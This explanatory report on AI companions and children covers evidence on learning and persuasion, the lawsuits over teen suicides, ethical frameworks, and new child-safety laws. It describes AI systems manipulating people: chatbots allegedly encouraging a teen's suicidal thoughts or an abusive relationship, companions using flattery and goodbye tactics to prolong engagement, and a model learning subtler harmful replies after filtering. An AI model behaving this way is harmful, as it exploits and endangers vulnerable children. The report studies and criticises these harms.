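AI can also change what adults do. Children of the Digital Age cites *AI Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, which reports two experiments from October 2026. In them, 14,779 British adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes, and the researchers measured real behaviour, such as signing petitions and dividing up charitable donations. If an AI can move an adult to act in seven minutes, it could plausibly influence a child over a year. However, the AIs in these experiments were trying to persuade people, whereas a companion that only agrees would tend to strengthen views a child already has. Neither effect has been measured over months in children. The second may be harder to notice because the child's opinions would seem to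 be her own.

### Learning and practice

The best evidence that companion systems benefit children comes from well-defined learning tasks. In *Dialogue with a Conversational Agent Promotes Children's Story Comprehension via Enhancing Engagement*, Xu, Aubele and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either a person or a smart speaker. For half of each group, the storyteller also asked questions about the story and responded to the answers. This conversation improved the children's understanding about as much with the smart speaker as with the person.

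This result is encouraging for the third bedtime story, but comprehension is only one reason to read to a child. The study also compared the machine with an adult the child didn't know, and it didn't examine how a family's evenings change when the machine takes over the reading.

Attachment may help children learn. The Digital Wellness Lab's *New Research* describes three studies in which children did simple maths with an interactive version of the cartoon character Dora the Explorer. Children who knew Dora better responded faster, and they talked more about the maths when the character replied to what they had said. The researchers could vary Dora's replies but not children's existing fondness for her, so something else might explain the link between familiarity and speed. If attachment does help, it could make a toy a better tutor but also harder for a child to stop using.

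Help during practice can leave students worse off later. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised maths with an ordinary one solved 48% more problems during practice but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided this harm, but didn't raise exam scores. The students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less, so asking them which version they liked would not have revealed the problem.

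The evidence on social practice is more limited. Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Social Skills in Children with ASD Using a Long-Term, In-Home Social Robot*, gave 12 autistic children a robot for a month. Each child spent half an hour a day playing social games with the robot and a caregiver. By the end, the children were better at following and directing other people's attention, even when the robot wasn't there. The study had no control group, so some of the gain might have come from a month of daily play with a caregiver. The robot also included the caregiver in every session, unlike a toy for solitary play.

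These studies suggest that how an AI system is designed matters more than whether a child uses one. A storyteller that asks questions, a tutor that gives hints and a robot that brings in a parent all require the child to take part. None of the experiments tested a general companion, whose purpose is to maintain a relationship.

### Deaths and lawsuits

The most serious allegations against chatbot companies come from families whose children have died. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued Google and Character.AI, which runs a companion app. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and contributed to his suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the app had caused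 his death.

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

In lawsuits over a child's death, the strongest evidence is often the conversation logs, which show what a chatbot wrote to the child. But the logs can't establish what the child would have done without the chatbot. The lawsuits also don't show how often such deaths happen, because they are filed only after a death, and nobody counts the distressed teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to call someone.

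## Acting for a child: whose judgement counts, and what designs and laws require

A teenager who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may ask it not to tell his parents, though most parents would want to know at once. Even a system that understood perfectly what the teenager and his parents wanted would still have to decide whose wishes to follow.

### Four standards, two hard cases

A system acting for a child could serve the child's present wishes, the parents' judgement, the child's interests, or the adult the child may become. Two invented cases show how these can differ. In the first, a father has read his daughter two stories and turned off the light, and she whispers to the home assistant to ask for a third. In the second, her 15-year-old cousin tells a chatbot that he is attracted to other boys and asks it not to tell his parents.

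| What the system serves | The girl | Her cousin |
|---|---|---|
| Present wishes | Tells the story | Keeps the secret |
| The parents' judgement | Refuses | Tells them, if they have asked to know about such things |
| The child's interests | Refuses if she needs the sleep | Keeps the secret unless he is in danger |
| The adult the child may become | Refuses if the extra story is turning into a habit | Probably keeps the secret, since he may later be glad he chose when to tell them |

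Present wishes are a better guide for the cousin than for the girl. He has some idea of what would happen if his parents knew his secret, whereas she can't judge at half past seven how tired she will be tomorrow. Parents' judgement is a better guide for the girl. Her father knows that she woke at five and has to deal with her in the morning, but the cousin's parents might react to his secret in a way that hurts him. Serving a child's interests requires someone to decide what they are, and adults disagree about that most sharply in cases like the cousin's.

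The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) combines these standards. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions by courts, public authorities and welfare institutions. Article 5 requires states to respect parents' role in guiding a child in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities", and Article 12 gives children a say, which carries more weight as they mature. At bedtime, the girl should get to explain why she wants another story, and her father should decide. The cousin's wishes deserve much more weight, and Article 16 also protects his privacy.

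The Convention doesn't specify how much weight to give each consideration, and a child's capacities don't all develop together. The cousin may be able to decide who knows about his sexuality but may be a poor judge of his own safety if he became depressed. A designer who reduced his maturity to a single number would misjudge one of these abilities. The Convention also binds governments, not companies, and the United States has never ratified it.

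### A right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in a 1980 essay, *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, that children hold some rights in trust. A four-year-old can't yet choose a religion, a career or a spouse, but adults can violate her right to choose by closing off the choice before she is old enough to make it. One of his examples was a 1972 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, leaving them with an education that prepared them for a farming life and little else.

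The main lesson of the two hard cases is to be careful with whatever can't be undone. One extra story doesn't limit what can happen later, but the assistant would bear more responsibility if the girl gradually stopped asking people to read to her. Telling the cousin's parents can't be undone, while a system that keeps quiet can still encourage him to tell them later. If he describes a plan to kill himself, however, keeping quiet becomes the irreversible choice, because he could die.

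No upbringing can keep every option open. Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that a child who samples everything may never learn what it is like to be committed to anything, and hours spent on the violin can't be spent on football. Feinberg also recognised that the adult whose choices we are protecting is partly a product of the upbringing we are trying to judge. Carroll and colleagues found the same circularity in systems that maximise what people want at the end. Feinberg proposed starting from the temperament and talents a child already shows, and letting her take a growing part in shaping herself. That is reasonable advice for a parent, but it is vague as guidance for programming a system. The open-future argument seems better at ruling things out, such as teaching a girl to distrust everyone except her toy, than at choosing between the violin and football.

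### Care instead of preference satisfaction

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares the main ways of training AI with what carers do. Engineers who write a reward function act like a superior setting incentives for a subordinate to follow. Parents also use incentives, which can backfire. An economist paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and found that she was force-feeding him water. A robot vacuum rewarded for collecting dirt can fail in the same way, by dumping dirt out to clean it up again. But Christian points out that parents use incentives as a short-term tactic within a relationship that has other aims.

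Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) comes closer to care, because the machine takes on another person's goals. Christian finds that it still falls short, because a young child can't demonstrate everything she needs, carers often help in ways nobody has asked for or shown them, and carers sometimes have to refuse. An IRL system watching a compulsive gambler, by contrast, would by default help him gamble.

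Christian suggests four possible grounds for refusing a child:

1. The carer has goals too, and a parent's wish that the child not be electrocuted overrides the child's wish to put metal in a socket.
2. The child's future self will be grateful.
3. The child's own goals conflict, and the carer serves the higher ones.
4. Some things are good for the child whether or not she wants them.

These overlap with the four standards but don't settle which should take priority. Christian's more distinctive claim is that true care includes helping people to care for one another and, eventually, to stop needing care. In Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "The Veldt", which Christian discusses, a house does everything for two children, who are horrified at the thought of tying their own shoes. By Christian's test, the girl should need a good bedtime assistant less each year, but a company that charges a monthly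 fee earns more if she keeps using it.

The psychologist Gopnik observes in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that people have always had to create intelligent, independent beings who share their values, namely their children. A carer passes on what earlier generations valued, but also gives a child a protected place to experiment and invent new goals, since each generation grows up in a slightly different world. A father extends his own interests to include those of his helpless infant. The two have nothing to trade, so their relationship doesn't fit the usual assumption in political and economic theories that independent people trade off their interests.

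Gopnik's proposal is partly about people caring for machines, which may one day need help forming their own goals, whereas Christian considers machines that care for people. Gopnik's description of care also fits Christian's case, because it includes teachers and therapists, who help others decide what they want.

This model handles changes in a child's wants much better than preference satisfaction does. Under it, those wants are supposed to change, so a carer who helps them change isn't malfunctioning. But the model doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A father who reads to his daughter every night is shaping her, and so are parents who raise their daughter to fear outsiders. People also trust carers for reasons that don't apply to a product. A parent usually loves the child, has known her all her life and will still be there when she is 20.

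### Counting the options a child has

Empowerment is the nearest thing to a formal version of this idea. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 as a measure of how much control someone has over what happens next:

E(s) = max I(a; s′)

Here s is the present situation, a is what the person does over some fixed number of steps, and s′ is the situation that results. I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much the choice of a tells you about s′, and the maximum is over all the ways the person could choose. When every action has a predictable result, the formula becomes much simpler:

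E(s) = log₂(number of different situations the person can bring about)

If the girl can reach any one of four toys, her empowerment over one step is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Moving four more toys down to her shelf raises it to 3 bits. But if the shelf is so wobbly that a random toy falls on her whichever one she reaches for, her empowerment is zero, however many toys there are.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues proposed in 2020 that an assistant could maximise a person's empowerment instead of inferring their goal. This avoids the problem that many rewards can fit the same behaviour, and it suits someone who doesn't yet know what she wants. An assistant built this way might teach the girl to open the toy box herself, which is roughly what Christian and Gopnik hope for.

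The objections are serious, and most of them show up in an ordinary evening:

- **Bad options count as much as good ones.** Unlocking the medicine cupboard increases the girl's empowerment.
- **The answer depends on how far ahead the assistant looks.** A sleeping child can bring about almost nothing in the next hour, so an assistant that looked only an hour ahead would keep her awake. One that looked ahead to tomorrow would want her rested.
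- **The designers decide what counts as different.** Ten distinct blocks can stand in a row in 3,628,800 orders, which is about 22 bits. Deciding whether to visit her grandmother is 1 bit. A system using that description would care mostly about blocks.
- **Commitment looks like a loss.** Keeping a promise or practising one instrument means giving up alternatives.
- **One person's options can reduce another's.** If the girl can always get a third story from the assistant, her father can no longer set bedtime. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner showed in 2025, in small simulated worlds, that helping one person in this way can disempower someone else.

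Designers could answer the first and third objections by giving more weight to options that matter more, but then they need to know what matters, which is the problem empowerment was meant to avoid. Empowerment seems more useful as a warning sign than as an objective. If a girl could get to sleep, settle a quarrel or fill an afternoon without the assistant last year and can't now, something has gone wrong, whatever she says she prefers.

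### What parents, experts and teenagers ask for

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, asked American adults what they considered acceptable in real conversations between young people and AI companions. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 had donated 253 chat logs from Character.AI, and the researchers chose eight excerpts about romance, emotional support and storytelling. After five pilot interviews, eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology each reviewed up to four excerpts.

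Parents tended to react to single events. One mention of suicide or one flirtatious line was enough for them to call a conversation high-risk. The experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. The two groups also disagreed about when a system should contact parents:

| | Parents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| When to alert parents | In a crisis, and often also for sex, drugs, bullying or disturbing characters | Only in a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm |
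| What to do otherwise | Send summaries or flagged topics | Offer the teenager resources or a human professional |
| Main worry | Missing a danger | Losing the teenager's trust |

One parent wanted an alert "even if it's the most minor conversation". One expert replied, in effect, that no teenager would willingly use a companion that logged everything for parents. Parents and experts both wanted alerts to explain the context and suggest how to start a conversation, rather than just forward a transcript.

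The cousin's secret is a case where parents' and experts' priorities conflict. Parents in the study preferred companions that reinforced the family's values, while experts wanted several perspectives and room for the teenager to explore. An answer that affirms same-sex attraction may look supportive to an expert and harmful to a conservative parent. One expert suggested that the chatbot ask what the teenager's family thinks, so that it supports him without ignoring the risk of conflict at home. Yu and colleagues recommend safeguards that families can adjust, within limits that respect the teenager's autonomy. Adjustable settings make the disagreement easier to manage, but they also give parents the power to decide what a 15-year-old may discuss, which is what the disagreement is about.

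The sample was small and came from an online recruitment site. The researchers interviewed only adults, so the young people who supplied conversations had no say about safeguards. There is less evidence on what children want, but it suggests they want privacy. Yu and colleagues cite earlier research in which teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages, while their parents thought nothing digital should be exempt from checks. In another study they cite, 76% of children's reviews of parental-control apps gave one star. This figure probably overstates children's hostility, because those who are happy with such an app have little reason to review it.

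### Design choices and the failures they address

Designers don't have to wait for agreement on whose judgement counts, because several safeguards address problems that almost nobody wants.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Stay uncertain and ask | Acting on a wrong guess about what a child wants | Her answer may change by tomorrow, and the question may suggest an idea to her |
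| Use what carers know | Misreading the child | Carers can be mistaken or have their own motives |
| Don't train on time spent or ratings | Learning to keep the child talking | The developer needs another measure of success |
| Limit memory and session length | Dependence that builds up over weeks | The system also forgets useful things |
| Set behaviour by age | Treating a four-year-old like a sixteen-year-old | The system has to find out the child's age, which is only a rough guide to maturity |
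| Test over several weeks | Harm that appears only gradually | Simulated children may not behave like real ones |

Suppose the assistant thinks the girl is equally likely to be hungry or stalling at bedtime. She then says she is hungry, which she would do on 90% of the evenings when she is hungry and 60% of those when she is stalling, so the odds that she is hungry rise to 1.5 to 1. Her father adds that she finished her dinner, which happens on 20% of the evenings when she is hungry at bedtime and 80% of those when she is stalling. The odds fall to 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 to 1, a probability of about 27%.

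The father's remark is useful here because it is evidence about a fact. His view on whether a hungry child should eat after brushing her teeth is a decision about how to raise her. A designer who puts both into the same formula will confuse what the father knows with what he is entitled to decide. In the cousin's case, even the factual evidence may mislead, because his parents may be confident but wrong about whom he is attracted to.

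A system that forgets each conversation can't easily become a confidant or learn which flattery works on which child. But it also can't detect patterns over time, which the experts in the interviews used to judge risk, or remember the name of the girl's rabbit. A possible compromise is to keep a record for safety checks and withhold it from the part of the system that talks to the child.

Testing over weeks is the only safeguard in the table aimed directly at slow changes in what a child wants. Tests with simulated users, like those Shen and colleagues ran, can screen out bad replies before release. But a company would need to follow real children, with their families' consent, to find out whether the children still ask their fathers for stories.

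### California's two laws

California has gone furthest in turning such designs into legal duties. Its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025, arguing in his veto message that it might amount to a total ban for minors and that minors need to learn to use AI safely.

A year later, legislators passed a replacement, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his suicide. Senator Steve Padilla's office reported in *A Victory for Children* that the vote was 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly. OpenAI supported the bill, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

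The law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. In *Adam's Law*, a law firm's analysis, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but SB 243, which supplies the definition, limits that exemption to devices that don't sustain a relationship. An assistant that told the girl a story every night would probably not be exempt.

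| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Users the company knows are minors | Every user under 18, or all users if the company doesn't determine ages |
| Time limits | A break reminder every three hours | One hour at a stretch and two hours a day |
| Memory of past conversations | No limit | Off by default, with more leeway from age 16 |
| Push notifications | No limit | Off by default |
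| Harmful behaviour | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit content | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour |

Only a parent can change the defaults on time, memory and notifications, which stay fixed if no parent's account is linked to the child's. Parents can also block access completely for a child under 16. The 14 kinds of behaviour listed in the full text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) include excessive flattery, simulated romantic interest, claims to have feelings, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A companion may not discourage a child from taking breaks or suggest that the child needs to come back often, which covers some of the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues documented.

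The law targets what a chatbot does and doesn't directly prohibit training it to maximise the time children spend with it. This could be a weakness, because a company that still rewarded long conversations might get behaviour that the law doesn't list. When Williams and colleagues filtered out one kind of harmful reply, their model sometimes learned a subtler one. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) does list a Michigan bill, passed by one chamber, with provisions on optimising for engagement.

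Age checks are also crude. From 2027, a phone's operating system will report to an app whether its user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. The youngest bracket groups four-year-olds with twelve-year-olds, so it barely reflects children's evolving capacities during the years when those capacities change most. On the web, companies will have to use methods such as facial age estimation or identity documents.

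The law protects a child's confidences more than Lecher (2026) suggested in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which reported that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. When the threat is credible and imminent, a company can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It may notify a parent only if that doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must tell the child. If the company knows that a child has seriously harmed herself because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

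This is closer to the experts' threshold than to the parents'. The law doesn't require a company to reveal the cousin's secret, but it preserves parents' existing right to request a child's personal information under state privacy law. So he can't be certain the secret is safe.

Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027, but the law's repeal of SB 243's rules for minors is not delayed. The text therefore appears to leave California without either set of rules for the first half of 2027. Two older duties remain in force throughout for users of all ages. Companies must tell users that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and they must maintain a suicide-prevention protocol.

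### Other states and Congress

By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in California, New York and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. In October, New York added a second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Companies must offer a way to verify age without a government document, and must delete the age data afterwards.

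Congress has moved more slowly. In June 2026 the House voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, which would require parental controls for AI chatbots and other services. A late compromise would let states keep stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). In August a Senate committee unanimously approved a rival bill that would impose a stronger duty to prevent harm. The two chambers would have to settle their differences, according to Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further by banning AI companions for minors.

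Critics object to these bills for different reasons. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to another federal bill on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Mullin has also warned that the KIDS Act would push services to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes bans and age verification and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports that technology companies have sought wording that would exempt some of their main products.

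The objection about parenting has some force against a ban, which overrides parents who think a companion would help their child. It has less force against California's defaults, because a parent can change them. But those defaults work worst for a teenager whose parents are absent or hostile, because he can't get any setting changed and the only adult who could help him is the parent he is avoiding.

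### Recording children and training on their data

An assistant that learns what a child wants has to record what she does, so privacy law may restrict it before chatbot law does. The main US law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13. It generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service collects a child's personal information, including voice recordings, if the service is aimed at children under 13 or its operator knows the user is under 13.

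Under a narrow exception, COPPA lets a service record a child's speech without prior consent if it uses the recording only to respond to her request and deletes it straight afterwards. A toy could therefore record "tell me a story" and respond with one. An IRL system couldn't use this exception to collect months of bedtime recordings, because it would keep and analyse them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tightened the rules in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply. Companies need separate consent to share a child's data with third parties unless the sharing is integral to the service, and the FTC stated that sharing data to train AI is not integral. They also can't keep the data indefinitely.

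Adam's Law extends some protection to everyone under 18. From July 2027, companies can't sell personal information that a child reveals to a companion, and can use it only for purposes such as providing the service she asked for, keeping users safe and meeting legal duties. The list doesn't include training future models, so a company wanting to train on a child's conversations would have to argue that one of the permitted purposes requires it. Advertisers can't use what she says to profile her, but the companion can still show her a clearly labelled advertisement based on an interest she expresses in the same session, such as one for a scooter if she says she wants one.

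These limits protect children but make some research harder. Checking whether an observer has correctly inferred what a four-year-old wants requires the kind of detailed record that the law discourages collecting. Studies with parental consent and strict deletion dates are possible, but they will probably remain small.

### Europe and the UK

The EU's AI Act addresses influence more directly than any American law does. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A doll that frightened a child into buying extras might fall under this ban, but an AI companion that slowly became a girl's favourite storyteller probably wouldn't, because no single effect is clearly a significant harm.

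Under EU data protection law, a service that relies on consent to process a child's data must get it from a parent if the child is under 16, though member states can lower that age to 13 at the lowest. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 to use AI companions without parental consent.

The UK regulates children's data through the Children's Code, which the Information Commissioner's Office has applied since 2021 to online services that under-18s are likely to use, including connected toys. Its first standard, taken from the UN Convention, is that designers should make the child's best interests a primary consideration. Services should keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason for it. If a service lets parents monitor a child, it should show the child an obvious sign when they are being monitored,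 which is close to what the experts wanted for teenagers.

The UK's Online Safety Act fits companions less well, because Parliament wrote it mainly for social media and search. Ofcom told companies in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share their creations with others. A companion that only talks to one child in private could fall outside those categories.

### What companies have promised, and who checks

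Companies have adopted different policies for minors. In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026. OpenAI accepts users from 13 and lets parents supervise teenagers' use. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to a teenager's have been able to set quiet hours, turn off memory and keep the conversations out of model training. OpenAI can also alert these parents to signs of acute distress. In December 2025 it added principles for under-18s to its published rules for models. These principles put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and favour support from people offline.

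A ban removes the risk of dependence on that product, but a lonely teenager may move to another one with fewer safeguards. Supervision keeps the benefits but depends on parents who are willing to set it up, and the children with the fewest people to turn to are the least likely to have such parents.

Outsiders can't yet say much about compliance. In the best-documented American case, Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million after the US government accused it of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' deletion requests. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test AI companions and limit harm to children.

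California's new audits will provide more evidence, but slowly. Existing chatbots need their first independent audit by January 2029, and the public will see only a high-level summary. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million, probably including most makers of companion apps and AI toys, are exempt until 2032. The law requires a risk assessment before release but sets no minimum length for tests, so a company could comply without observing any relationship for as long as a month.

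Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but only over actual harm. Emotional harm has to amount to serious distress, which a girl who had come to prefer the assistant's stories to her father's would not show.
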